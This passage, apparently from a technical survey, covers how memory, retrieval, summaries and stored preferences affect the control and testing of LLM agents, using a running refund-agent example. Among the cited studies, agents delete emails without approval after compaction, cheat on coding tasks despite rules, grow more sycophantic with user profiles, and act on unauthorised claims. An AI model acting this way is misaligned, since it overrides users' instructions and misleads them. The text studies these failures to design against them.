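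*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAM, a benchmark that uses much longer conversations. It has 100, ranging from 100,000 to 10 million tokens, with 20 questions each. The paper also introduces LIGHT, which combines a scratchpad of important facts, the most recent turns and passages retrieved from the whole conversation. Before each answer, a model filters out the parts of the scratchpad that aren't relevant to the question.

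With Llama 4 Maverick, LIGHT scored 35.8 percent on the shortest conversations, compared with 32.3 for plain retrieval and 24.0 for the full history. On the longest, it scored 26.6, compared with 24.9 for retrieval and 10.4 for as much of the recent history as the model could read. Retrieval by itself therefore accounts for most of the gain over the plain history. Tavakoli and colleagues also removed each part of LIGHT in turn:

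| Part removed | Score at 100,000 tokens | Score at 500,000 and 1 million | Score at 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | No change | Lower | −8.5% |
| Scratchpad | −1.1% | Lower | −3.7% |
| Scratchpad filter | −2.2% | Lower | −8.3% |
| Recent turns | 1.6%, direction unclear | Slightly higher | −5.7% |

In the shortest conversations, the scratchpad contained what retrieval would have found. In longer ones, the system had to compress the scratchpad repeatedly, which probably explains why retrieval mattered much more. The recent turns seldom mattered because few questions were about them.

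BEAM measures recall rather than control, because each question comes at the end of a finished conversation and nobody edits the memory to see whether the answer changes. Its questions about instructions that the user gave earlier come closest to measuring control. On these, LIGHT raised Llama's score at 10 million tokens from 25 to 50 percent, although that comparison seems to involve only 20 questions. On questions about contradictory statements, no combination of model and method scored above 6 percent at any conversation length.

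### When an earlier fact decides the action

A recall test would give the refund agent full marks for telling Davis that they agreed on $18, even if it then refunded $12. MERIT, the benchmark Mishra and Mishra used to measure the ignore rate, scores the refund itself. Each MERIT story consists of four to six sessions, called episodes. In the hardest stories, the customer revises the agreed fact before letting the agent act on it.

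In early trials, some agents issued the refund too soon, which made the later task look solved before it had begun. MERIT therefore counts a success only if the database reaches the right state during the episode being scored.

The study covers 23,440 episodes in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. Of these, 9,940 came from a pilot with GPT-4.1-mini and the rest from a second stage with three models. In the pilot, agents without memory solved none of the tasks that depended on an earlier fact, in any domain or at any difficulty. They solved 83 to 100 percent of the other tasks, so they could use the tools and failed only because they lacked the fact.

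Mishra and Mishra compared five kinds of memory. One puts every earlier transcript in the prompt, and another retrieves the most similar passages. A third has a model rewrite a running summary after each episode. The fourth is a fact store with *update-on-write*, which means that a new value replaces the old one when the harness saves it. The fifth combines this store with retrieval. These are the pilot's success rates when the fact had changed:

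| Memory | Customer support | IT operations | Personal assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrieval | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Rewritten summary | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Update-on-write store | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Retrieval did badly because Davis's two agreements are equally similar to her request, so the prompt contains both $12 and $18 with nothing to show which came later. The store avoids this conflict by overwriting $12 with $18. A model that rewrites a summary also tends to keep the latest value. Full transcripts also worked, scoring 0.95 to 1.00, because they are in chronological order.

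The combined memory scored 0.50 to 0.80, below the store alone in every domain. The store supplied the current value, but retrieval put the old one back in the prompt. *Stale memory*, a stored fact that is no longer true, can therefore lower scores even when the current fact is also in the prompt.

Retrieval found the current value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30, an ignore rate of 45 percent. The three retrieval scores correspond to 30 successes in what appear to be 60 tasks, so failed searches can explain only about five of the 30 failures, and better search would hardly have helped. In the other 25 failures, the right value was in the prompt. According to Mishra and Mishra, the agents chose the old value, averaged the two or asked the customer. The 45 percent rate therefore describes prompts with conflicting facts and shouldn't be applied to every agent.

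Agents also failed to use facts when none conflicted. On tasks that needed several facts at once, agents with full transcripts failed to use all the facts they had in up to half of the episodes. In customer support, their success rate was 0.60, although every fact was in the prompt.

How facts get into a store matters as much as the type of store. When Mishra and Mishra replaced hand-written extraction rules with a language model, the fact store's success on the multi-fact IT tasks fell from 1.00 to 0.40, because the model missed facts that the rules had caught. But summaries written by a model did better on changed facts, scoring at least 0.70, while summaries made by cutting off text scored between 0 and 0.15.

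The second stage used GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Across models and domains, retrieval scored from 0.30 to 0.95 on changed facts, while the store scored 0.70 to 1.00 and the rewritten summary 0.80 to 1.00. With GPT-4.1-mini, retrieval scored 0.45, 0.90 and 0.75 on three versions of the customer support test. This variation suggests that retrieval makes an agent less predictable, but the versions seem to contain different tasks, and measuring predictability would require repeating the same tasks.

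MERIT has other limits. It tests rebuilt versions of each type of memory, so the results don't rank commercial products. The main runs used small or older models and scripted customers, and each score seems to rest on about 20 tasks. A check with Claude Sonnet 5 in customer support gave the same pattern, with scores of 0.75 for retrieval, 0.90 for the combination and 1.00 for both the store and the summary. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 0.75 even with full transcripts. It quoted the agreed amount correctly but asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the new amount was its own earlier confirmation. A shop might well prefer that it ask for approval, and the failure concerns how much authority the model gives stored text rather than its memory.

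### Recognising two versions of one fact

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested the retrieval step separately, using 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. When a question asked for the current value, similarity search ranked an outdated value first 53 percent of the time. Sorting the two best matches by date raised the share of questions for which the current value ranked first from 46 to 92.5 percent.

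Sorting the results leaves the old value in the prompt, and one of the two models that Murshed tested answered worse with sorted results than with unsorted ones. He also compared two memories that returned the same first result for every question. One had removed the old versions, and the other still listed them further down. Without dates in the prompt, accuracy with the two memories differed by 29.5 percentage points for one model and 65.6 for the other. This supports the explanation for MERIT's combined memory and means that a designer can't judge a memory by its top search result.

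Overwriting works only if the harness can identify which statements concern the same fact. Simple text matching put the current value first 97.2 percent of the time when every statement used a person's full name, but only 16.9 percent of the time when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". With matching by embedding similarity, which many memory products use, the rate fell from 85.9 to 51.3 percent. A method that compares fragments of names reached 71.4 percent, and using it to interpret the question raised this to 83.1 percent.

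A shop has an easier task because its orders have numbers. The harness can file each fact under a customer, an order and a field, and overwrite the value whenever all three match:

```
customer: Mei Davis
order: W2890441
field: agreed partial refund
value: $18
status: on hold until she confirms there is no leak
source: second conversation, her third message
previous value: $12 (in the log, never in the prompt)
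```

A person can check the entry against its source and use the log to undo a wrong overwrite. The old amount never appears in the model's input.

Other tests also show that replacing old values helps. On a set of questions about conflicting facts, *TEPA* (2026) reports a score of 0.890 for a memory that replaces old values with new ones and 0.583 for one that only adds. However, the cause of failure varies between systems. *SAGE* (2026) traced 39 errors about updated facts, and in 36 of them the right memories were in the store but not among the ten that the search returned. MERIT's agents mostly had the right value but didn't use it. A designer can tell which of these problems to fix by checking whether the right value is in the prompt.

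Customers don't always announce a change. If Davis mentions that she has moved to Leeds, her delivery address is out of date, but she hasn't given a new one. *STALE* (2026) covers 400 such situations. Models that recognised a memory as outdated often failed to apply the new information, and questions that assumed the old situation easily misled them. In Davis's case, such a question might be "Will it come to Oak Street as usual?" Resolving conflicts when saving a fact also helped. For an address, the harness could mark the old value as doubtful and have the agent ask about it.

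### Memory the agent must choose to consult

Storing correct facts does not help if the model never retrieves them. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) gave a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 5 a programming task, a store of four relevant notes and tools for searching the store, and told the agent to use the tools. The agent made no memory calls in 114 turns.

In two other runs, the harness inserted the notes. It put a short index in the prompt at the start and added a warning about a particular file when the agent first opened it. The agents then began using the memory tools themselves, to read a note in full or replace an outdated one. For a refund agent, the harness could similarly insert Davis's agreement whenever the agent looks up her order.

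Saha, who also wrote the memory software, showed that insertion gets notes into the prompt, but not that it improves the work. All 12 scored runs passed the tests, including those without any memory. The runs with inserted notes took 95 and 102 turns, compared with 114, a difference that could easily be chance.

Using stored facts is hardest when no question prompts the agent to search for them. In *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user might mention putting a cello in a taxi's boot and, many turns later, write that he has arrived. The agent should remind him about the cello. The two messages share almost no words, so a similarity search for "I've arrived" is unlikely to find the first one. Leading models answered about 98 percent of direct questions about such facts correctly, but were worse at raising them unprompted. The benchmark also includes cases where the user has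 already dealt with the problem and the agent should stay silent.

| GPT-4.1 with | Speaks up when it should | Stays silent when it should | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 55.0% | 76.8% | 60.0% |
| Retrieval | 48.4% | 62.6% | 51.6% |
| Mem0 | 52.5% | 55.7% | 53.2% |
| Key facts always in the prompt | 64.6% | 54.7% | 62.3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that an agent needs some memory that is always visible. Their version, a simplified Letta, produced more reminders but also many more unnecessary ones. It ranks first overall only because the benchmark has over three times as many cases that call for a reminder as cases that don't. If both kinds of case counted equally, using the full conversation would score higher, at 66 percent to 60 percent. Before a company puts every stored fact in every prompt, it should find out how often its agent raises things that no longer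 matter.

### What gets lost in a summary

When a conversation outgrows the context window, many harnesses have a model summarise it and continue from the summary, which is called *compaction*. The summary is mainly meant to let the agent continue the task, so it can easily leave out instructions about how the agent should do it.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, when the user wrote something like "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with violations. With the same summaries and mailboxes, repeating the instruction in the user's next message cut the violations to 13. This is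 good evidence that the missing instruction caused many of the deletions, but also that the agent can disobey an instruction that is in its prompt.

In a broader test, they added one standing instruction to each of many long conversations and had several models summarise the conversations. On average, only 17 percent of the instructions survived. Instructions about how to work survived least often, and marking an instruction as important helped only modestly. The added instructions often had little to do with the rest of the conversation, which may make them easier to drop. But among 126 instructions already present in real coding tasks, no summariser kept more than 28.6 percent.

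Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that summaries retained more in 44 real coding sessions, keeping 81 percent of what users had asked for. The summaries lost only 6 percent of requests about what to build, the largest group, but 36 percent of instructions about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can reread its files to see what it is building, but an instruction to leave something alone may exist only in the conversation.

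Researchers also gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. The first summary left out about one rule on average, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth nearly all of them. Each new summary starts from the previous one, so a lost rule rarely comes back. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7, although both were instructed to keep constraints when summarizing. Cheating began before the first summary, so this experiment doesn't show that lost rules cause it. Summarizing earlier and more often made no measurable difference to the task scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so a designer who watched only the score wouldn't notice that the rules were gone.

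Compacting earlier can preserve a larger share of instructions in each summary. Wang and colleagues found that summaries of 10,000-token conversations with many tool calls kept up to about 90 percent of instructions, far more than summaries of 100,000-token ones. But compacting earlier also means summarizing more often, and Salle and colleagues found that the losses from repeated summaries add up.

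Storing important text outside the summary avoids this choice. Saha gave a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent ten facts and then forced 108 compactions. Of the 108 summaries, 106 contained none of the facts, including the first. In a second run, the harness reinserted the facts after each of 138 compactions, using about 240 tokens, and all ten reached the agent every time. This protected only what the harness had stored, which did not include the work plan. The agent eventually reported on "Phase 52" of a job with sixteen phases.

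In a customer service agent, the designer's rules are usually safe from compaction because the harness sends the system prompt with every call. Compaction can lose the customer's instructions, such as Davis's request to hold her refund, and any promises the agent has made. Wang and colleagues use a small model that reads each user message, copies any standing instruction to a separate list and adds the list after the summary. The list kept 90 to 95 percent of the instructions. On questions with one answer that followed the instruction and one that broke it, compliance rose from about 54 percent, little better than guessing, to between 93 and 96 percent. The inbox agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions after the user had repeated the instruction. For refunds and other actions that are hard to undo, the harness should therefore also block the tool call until the customer approves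 it.

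## Deciding how much memory counts and who may change it

A fact in an agent's memory can be correct and current and still have too much influence. For example, a shop's agent has stored Mei Davis's preferences for brief replies and for refunds on her gift card. When she asks how the shop's warranty works, which takes a few paragraphs to explain, the agent gives her one line. When she returns a jacket that her sister paid for, the agent proposes putting the money on Davis's gift card. Both notes are accurate, but the agent applied them to cases they weren't meant for. Preventing this means deciding how much each piece of memory should count and who may write or change it.

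### Asking an agent to rely less on its past

Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Memory Usage*, treat reliance on memory as something users should be able to adjust. A researcher may want an assistant to continue a project exactly as planned one day and to look at it afresh the next. To study this, they had a model invent 400 long projects, half in research and half in tutoring, and write summaries of each project's history to serve as memory for more than 10,000 requests.

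A second model scores each response from 1 to 5 for its dependence on memory. A response at level 1 draws on general knowledge and uses the project only as a topic. At level 3, the memory shapes what the response covers, but much of the reasoning is new. At level 5, the response reads like the next entry in the project's log. If the user wants level $p$ and the response $y$ scores $D(y)$, the *alignment error* is

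$$\delta = |D(y) - p|$$

In a sample of 100 pairs of responses, people's judgments of which response relied more on memory matched the scores 83 percent of the time.

Asking models to rely less on memory had little effect. The researchers told four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rely on memory a little, moderately or heavily, and most responses scored 4 or 5 regardless. In one example, a user asked for new ideas and told the model to ignore the project's old framework, which sorted training documents into ten groups by difficulty. The model proposed ten groups again. The old plan was still in the prompt, so the model could copy it, much as agents copy retrieved examples.

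This also made it hard to collect training data, because models seldom produced a low-reliance response on request. Huang and colleagues therefore sampled responses, scored them, and rewrote each request to match the level of reliance the response already had. They fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on 7,000 of these pairs, then used reinforcement learning with a reward that combined low alignment error, task quality and general quality.

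| Average alignment error | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.59 | 1.57 |
| Request with a description of the desired level | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| After fine-tuning | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.19 | 1.13 |

These gains are smaller than they look. If the requests were spread evenly over the five levels, a model that always wrote at level 4 would have an average error of 1.4, the same as GPT-5. A model that always wrote at level 3 would score 1.2, about as well as the trained models. A small study gives better evidence that the control works, though loosely. People compared two responses written for different levels and correctly picked the one meant to rely more on memory 77 percent of the time for the trained 8B model, and 65 percent for the untrained model given a description of the level.

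Training barely affected general quality. On AlpacaEval, a test of everyday requests, the 8B model's score fell from 10.49 to 10.43. This is reassuring, although training had also rewarded high scores on a similar measure of quality.

Removing some of the memory from the prompt worked nearly as well as training the model. When another model chose which memories to keep for the desired level of reliance on memory, a judge preferred the trained 8B model's responses only 51.7 percent of the time, and the trained 4B model's 58.6 percent of the time. This is useful because most designers can't retrain their model. Selecting text also suits a refund agent better than a single setting for all memory. Lowering the agent's overall reliance might fix the one-line answer about the warranty, but it might also make the agent disregard the $18 it agreed to refund.

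### Personal details nobody asked for

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for three kinds of excess: mentioning personal details that a question doesn't call for, agreeing too readily, and giving nearly the same personalised answer to different questions. Across 1,700 test items, adding memory lowered models' scores by 26 to 61 percent. Some of this drop was inevitable, since a model with no record of a user's hobbies can't bring them up. The differences between memory systems are more informative. On questions unrelated to the user, GPT-4o-mini scored 78 out of 100 with plain retrieval but only 38 with MemU, which condenses past conversations into a richer picture of the user.

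The memory systems usually returned something even when the store held nothing relevant, and the models then gave each token of memory more than twice as much attention as each token of the question. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that returning only close matches reduces irrelevant details but also makes models miss memories they need. Raising the minimum similarity from 0 to 60 percent cut the rate of irrelevant personal details from 50 percent to 0, but raised the rate at which models failed to use a needed memory from 20 to 97 percent. Both effects were smaller when a model chose the memories, with irrelevant details falling to 31 percent and missed memories rising from 19 to 27 percent.

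Prompts helped more here than in the experiment on reliance levels. The prompt with the best balance, which was refined by automatic trial and error, told the model to sort memories by relevance and never to treat the user's opinions as facts. An instruction about which memories to use may be easier to follow than one about how much to use them.

In PersistBench, the median failure rate among 18 models was 53 percent for irrelevant details and 97 percent for undue agreement. These figures describe hard cases rather than ordinary conversations, because Pulipaka and colleagues deliberately searched for combinations of memories and questions that cause failures, and they counted a case as failed if any of three replies went wrong. Designers can still learn from the results that using relevant memories and ignoring irrelevant ones are separate abilities. GPT-5.2 let irrelevant details into only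 4 percent of cases but missed useful memories in 23 percent, while Claude Opus 4.5 let irrelevant details into 18 percent and missed useful memories in 2 percent. Testing only one ability would therefore rank the two models wrongly for many jobs.

### Profiles and agreeable answers

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied how real users' chat histories affect it. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from posts by people whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

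With no history in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic replies 30 percent of the time. Adding a short profile based on a student's chats raised this by about 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change. The full conversations had a much smaller effect on the three models that changed, at 12, 2 and 4 points respectively. However, the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may account for some of the difference.

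Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether the content of a user's profile, and not just its presence, makes a model more likely to agree with the user. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and counted only agreement with claims that deserved a challenge. Putting the matching user's profile just before the message raised this agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. It rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Another user's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about maths, science and coding slightly reduced agreement, so neither the presence of a profile nor the length of the prompt explains the result. When that conversation came between the profile and the message, the profile's effect fell to 3.9 points. A designer could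 therefore try putting the profile further from the customer's message, but would have to check that the agent still used it when it should.

The way a system extracts memories can make a model more likely to err in the user's favour. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tests this with conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, followed by a question that the belief bears on. It measures the share of questions that the model answers correctly by itself but gets wrong, in the user's favour, after the conversation. For GPT-5.2 on moral questions, this share was 5.7 percent with the whole conversation in the prompt and 41.2 percent with memories that Mem0 had extracted from it. On science questions the share rose much less, from 1.1 to 3.5 percent.

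The likely reason is that extraction saved the user's claim and dropped the assistant's answer to it. With Mem0, it hardly mattered whether the assistant had supported the claim or criticised it (43.7 and 42.1 percent). When the user took the claim back, the rate fell to 6.9 percent. Bensal and colleagues tried three repairs on Mem0 and also checked how well the model could still recall facts:

| Memory | Sycophancy on moral questions | Accuracy on a recall test |
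|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| With a warning that memories may be opinions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| With the assistant's messages included | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Replaced by a summary of both sides | 12.8% | 75.7% |

To include the assistant's messages, the researchers had to label them as the user's, so the resulting memories often mixed up who believed what. A shop that writes its own extraction rules can avoid this. If Davis insists that she can return opened items and the agent corrects her, the note should be "Davis believed opened items are returnable; the agent told her they are not." Shortening it to "Opened items are returnable" would record her mistake as the shop's policy.

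### Recording who said what

That short note has also lost its source, so the agent can't tell what it may do with the information. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this *authority collapse* in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They built 350 pairs of conversation histories, mostly from airline and retail service tasks. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, but in one the user makes it and in the other it comes from a source that can't speak for the user. For example, Davis might tell the agent that she has moved to Leeds, or a courier might write it in a note. If she later asks the agent to update her address, it should use her own statement but check the courier's.

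The researchers tested seven models with each of seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most of them adapted from well-known products. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some claims ended up with more authority than their source allowed. The models left out most of the unauthorised claims. Of those they kept, about two-thirds lost the information that should have limited their use.

To see what happens next, Zhan and colleagues gave agents a memory and a task that depended on it:

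| What the agent received | Acted without authority | Acted correctly when authorised |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with its source in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim, with a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim, with an authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim, with its source and a label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Given only the claim, agents could not tell the two cases apart and acted on about half of each. The general warning reduced authorised and unauthorised actions equally, so agents acted less often but were no better at distinguishing the cases. Labels worked far better. In a test of a complete system, where a model traced each memory to its source message and code assigned the label, unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, while authorised actions barely changed, from 139 to 140.

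The benchmark's policy is too simple for a shop, because it always accepts the user's words as authorisation for an action and never accepts a tool's output. The refund agent should rely on the order database for whether a parcel has arrived, on Davis for what she wants, and only on the designer for which refunds the shop allows. A label should therefore state what a memory may be used to decide, as well as where it came from.

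### A stored preference against a rule

None of these experiments tests what happens when a stored preference conflicts with a designer's rule. The rule should take precedence, but the way assistants usually load memories makes this less certain. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, current assistants typically insert stored memories into the system prompt. In the refund agent, "She likes refunds on her gift card" would then appear in the same block of text as "Refunds go only to the original payment method", with nothing to distinguish the preference from the rule.

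A memory-edit test can show whether a stored preference weakens a rule in a particular agent. After the shop bans gift-card refunds, the tester takes frozen transcripts in which a customer asks for one and samples the next reply with and without the stored preference. If the agent refuses in 19 of 20 runs without the preference and 12 of 20 with it, the preference is weakening the rule. The designer can then label the preference, move it out of the system prompt, or omit it when the conversation concerns a refund, and run the test again. Whatever the result, the refund tool's code should reject gift-card refunds, because even the best-labelled memories in the authority experiment led to some forbidden actions.

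### Memories whose reasons have gone

Overwriting an old value keeps a fact up to date when someone states the new value, but not when something else the fact depended on changes. Suppose the agent noted in May that Davis's refund could go on her gift card, which was right under version 3 of the refund policy. In June the shop issues version 4, which doesn't mention Davis, so nothing overwrites the note.

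Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, studied this problem with agents that publish software and other items. An item passes a check only if nothing is wrong with it and everything it depends on passes too:

$$\text{pass}(v) = \text{own}(v) \wedge \bigwedge_{u \,:\, v \to u} \text{pass}(u)$$

Here $v$ is a particular version of an item, $\text{own}(v)$ is true if that version has no fault of its own, and each $u$ is something $v$ depends on. In one simulated history, a library passes its check because the model it uses passes, and the model passes because its signing key is valid. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. The agent still has a note that the library passed, and it publishes the library.

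With a memory of separate facts, agents published 62 percent of the items that had become unsafe in this way. The rate was still 25 percent when the memory's writer and reader could see the whole store, so a longer prompt isn't enough. When an agent reaches a conclusion, the researchers' system, Tether, records what the conclusion depends on. Before every later task, code follows these links through the whole store and marks a conclusion as unsettled if anything it depends on has failed or has a newer version. The agent must then check that conclusion again. This cut unsafe publications to 0.3 percent, with 37 percent fewer checks than verifying everything.

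Tether's weak point is recording the links. When the conversation mentioned a dependency in a different session from the check, its rate of unsafe publications rose to between 9 and 22 percent. A shop can avoid much of this because its harness already has the policy's version number and can attach it to a note without relying on a model. A cruder method is to discard every stored conclusion whenever anything fails. Wang and colleagues found that this was just as safe as Tether but required 32 percent more checks. This simpler method may be the better choice for a shop whose policy changes twice a year.

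### What users can see and edit

Anyone able to write to an agent's memory can influence what the agent does. The designer therefore has to record where each item came from, limit who may write it, set a time or event after which it lapses, and have a person review changes that could cost money. For the refund agent, the permissions might look like this:

| Stored text | Who may write it | What it may decide | When it lapses |
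|---|---|---|---|
| Refund rules | The designer | Which refunds the shop allows | When a new version replaces them |
| Order status and prices | The harness, from the order database | Whether a return is possible | At the next lookup |
| The agreed $18 refund | The harness, once Davis confirms it | The amount of that one refund | When the shop pays it |
| Davis's preferences | Davis, or the agent from her own words | Her choice among allowed options | When she changes them, or after a year without use |
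| The agent's conclusions | The agent | Nothing, until code has checked their reasons | When one of those reasons changes |

Letting users manage memory themselves is an older idea. *Memory Sandbox* (Huang, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023) presented a chat interface that displayed the agent's memory as movable blocks. Users could hide a block from the model, edit or delete it, condense several into a summary, or drag one into another conversation. The screen showed users the same memory the model received. The designers had not yet tested the interface with users, so the paper could not show whether people would use these controls well.

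Commercial assistants now give users some control over memory. ChatGPT, for example, has two kinds. According to OpenAI's help pages, saved memories stay until the user deletes them, while details drawn from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates what it treats as useful. Deleting a chat doesn't delete a memory saved from it, so a user who wants to remove something completely must delete both. If a user turns off references to past chats, OpenAI schedules the information drawn from them for deletion within 30 days, but the chats remain.

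Much of this memory now forms without any request from the user. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes a background process that picks out useful details from past chats. It also cites OpenAI figures showing that ChatGPT's score for following preferences rose from 55.3 to 71.3 percent. A score like that doesn't count the times an assistant follows a preference when it shouldn't.

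### When the customer and the designer disagree

A chatbot for personal use can let its user delete nearly everything, but a refund agent can't, because some of what it stores about Davis also belongs to the shop. If she turns memory off, the agent should delete her preference for brief replies but keep the agreement to pay her $18. The shop can keep agreements and past returns as business records, which she can read and dispute but not rewrite. Otherwise she could erase the record that she had already used her one return, or change the agreed $18 to $80.

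Even preferences need some limits. In a free-text box, Davis might write "Always refund me to my gift card", which reads like an instruction to the agent. A menu of currently allowed refund methods gives her the same choice and leaves the model less to misinterpret.

The designer can also overreach, for example by deleting the preference for gift-card refunds from every customer's entry when the shop stops offering them. This is the quickest fix, but Davis put the preference there, it may still be a useful hint when she pays for an exchange, and the shop may bring the refunds back. It would be better to keep the preference, leave it out of prompts about refunds, and show her that it no longer applies to them.

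User editing makes the agent somewhat less predictable for the designer. Thousands of customers will word their entries in ways that no one at the shop anticipated, and each entry becomes part of a prompt. Before changing a refund rule, the designer should therefore test the new version with both tidy entries written for the test and a sample of real ones, with customers' names removed.

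## Testing the whole agent and tracing a failure

The refund agent now has a scratchpad, retrieved examples and a long-term store. Even if each passed its own tests, customers will use an agent that combines all three. Before the shop releases it, the designer needs to know whether the three together give more control than no memory, and which of them are responsible.

### Eight versions of one agent

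An agent with three parts that can each be on or off has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. Each version handles the same tasks several times, with the same model, system prompt, tools and simulated customer. This design is a *full factorial* test. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* used it to test three tools, each switched on or off, in an agent that translates mathematics into a form a computer can check.

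Suppose the eight refund agents have these success rates:

| | Neither | Examples only | Store only | Examples and store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without scratchpad | 60% | 64% | 68% | 62% |
| With scratchpad | 66% | 69% | 75% | 68% |

If the designer adds only one part to the plain agent, each of the three parts helps, by 6, 4 and 8 points. So the designer installs all three and gets 68 percent success. Removing one part at a time from the full agent is also misleading. Success rises to 69 percent without the store, which makes the store look useless, but the best agent has the scratchpad and the store and no examples. Perhaps the old examples and the customers' stored preferences both favour gift cards, and together they outweigh the shop's new rule.

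To estimate the average effect of a part, the designer compares the four versions that have it with the four that don't. The scratchpad adds 6 points. The examples subtract 1.5 points on average, but they add 3.5 without the store and subtract 6.5 with it. The difference between those two effects, 10 points, is the *interaction*. The design is efficient because every conversation counts towards the average effect of all three parts. But the interaction's margin of error is twice as wide as an average effect's, so estimating it equally precisely takes four times as many conversations.

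Real interactions may be weaker than this. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent parts, including memory, on question answering and maths. In every setting, some smaller combination matched or beat the agent with all five. Yet on one task, a formula that added up the parts' separate effects predicted scores better than one that included interactions between pairs. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (Chong, 2026) tested combinations of four features of a document-search system. A completeness check added 0.51 points on a five-point scale when one of the other features was absent, and 0.27 when it was present. This was the only clear interaction of the eleven, and chance could explain one in eleven. Still, MERIT's fact store did worse when combined with retrieval, so a designer can't assume that separate gains will add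 up.

A component's effect on an agent also depends on the language model. In Liu's tests, adding self-reflection to a tool-using agent lowered its score from 0.284 to 0.212 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and raised it from 0.369 to 0.441 with a 70-billion-parameter one. Anyone who changes the model should therefore repeat the test.

When memory is on, it also matters what the agent receives from it. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), an agent that received selected reminders had better average results on τ²-bench than one that saw its whole memory at every step. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends at least three versions for testing memory. For the refund agent, a ninth version could receive the customer's earlier conversations unedited, to test whether condensing them into facts helps.

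The designer should measure control as well as success, because the memory store might help the agent complete more tasks but also make it slower to adopt a new rule. The designer can do this by calculating pass^k and outcome consistency for each of the eight versions, then changing the gift-card rule and running a memory-edit test on each version.

### How many tasks are enough

Suppose one version succeeds on 60 percent of its tasks and another on 70 percent, with 100 separate tasks for each. The 95 percent margin of error on the difference is

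$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.13$$

The real effect could therefore be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 23. With 400 tasks per version, the margin falls to 6.6 points, which is enough to rule out a loss.

Giving both versions the same tasks narrows the margin, because only the tasks on which they differ affect the comparison. Suppose that, out of 100 shared tasks, both versions solve 55, both fail 25, only the new version solves 15, and only the old one solves 5. The totals are still 70 and 60. If $b$ and $c$ are the numbers that only one version solved, the margin is

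$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20 - 0.01}{100}} \approx 0.085$$

The range is now 1.5 to 18.5 points, with the same number of conversations. If one version's success on a task were unrelated to the other's, the two would differ on about 46 of the 100 tasks, and testing both on the same tasks would not narrow the range.

Small tests often miss real gains. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that a test with 60 shared tasks would detect a true gain of 10 points only 56 percent of the time, and a gain of 5 points 8 percent of the time. Detecting a 5-point gain 80 percent of the time would take 157 tasks. Those figures assume that no task gets worse, which is optimistic for a change to memory. If the two versions differ on 20 percent of tasks, as in the example above, detecting a gain 80 percent of the time takes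 about 155 tasks for a 10-point gain and 625 for a 5-point gain.

Running the same tasks again doesn't substitute for adding new ones. Repeated runs average out the randomness in each task's result, but the agent's gain also varies from task to task, and only more tasks reduce that uncertainty. With $n$ tasks and $m$ runs of each, the variance of the average gain is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{tasks}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{m}\right)$$

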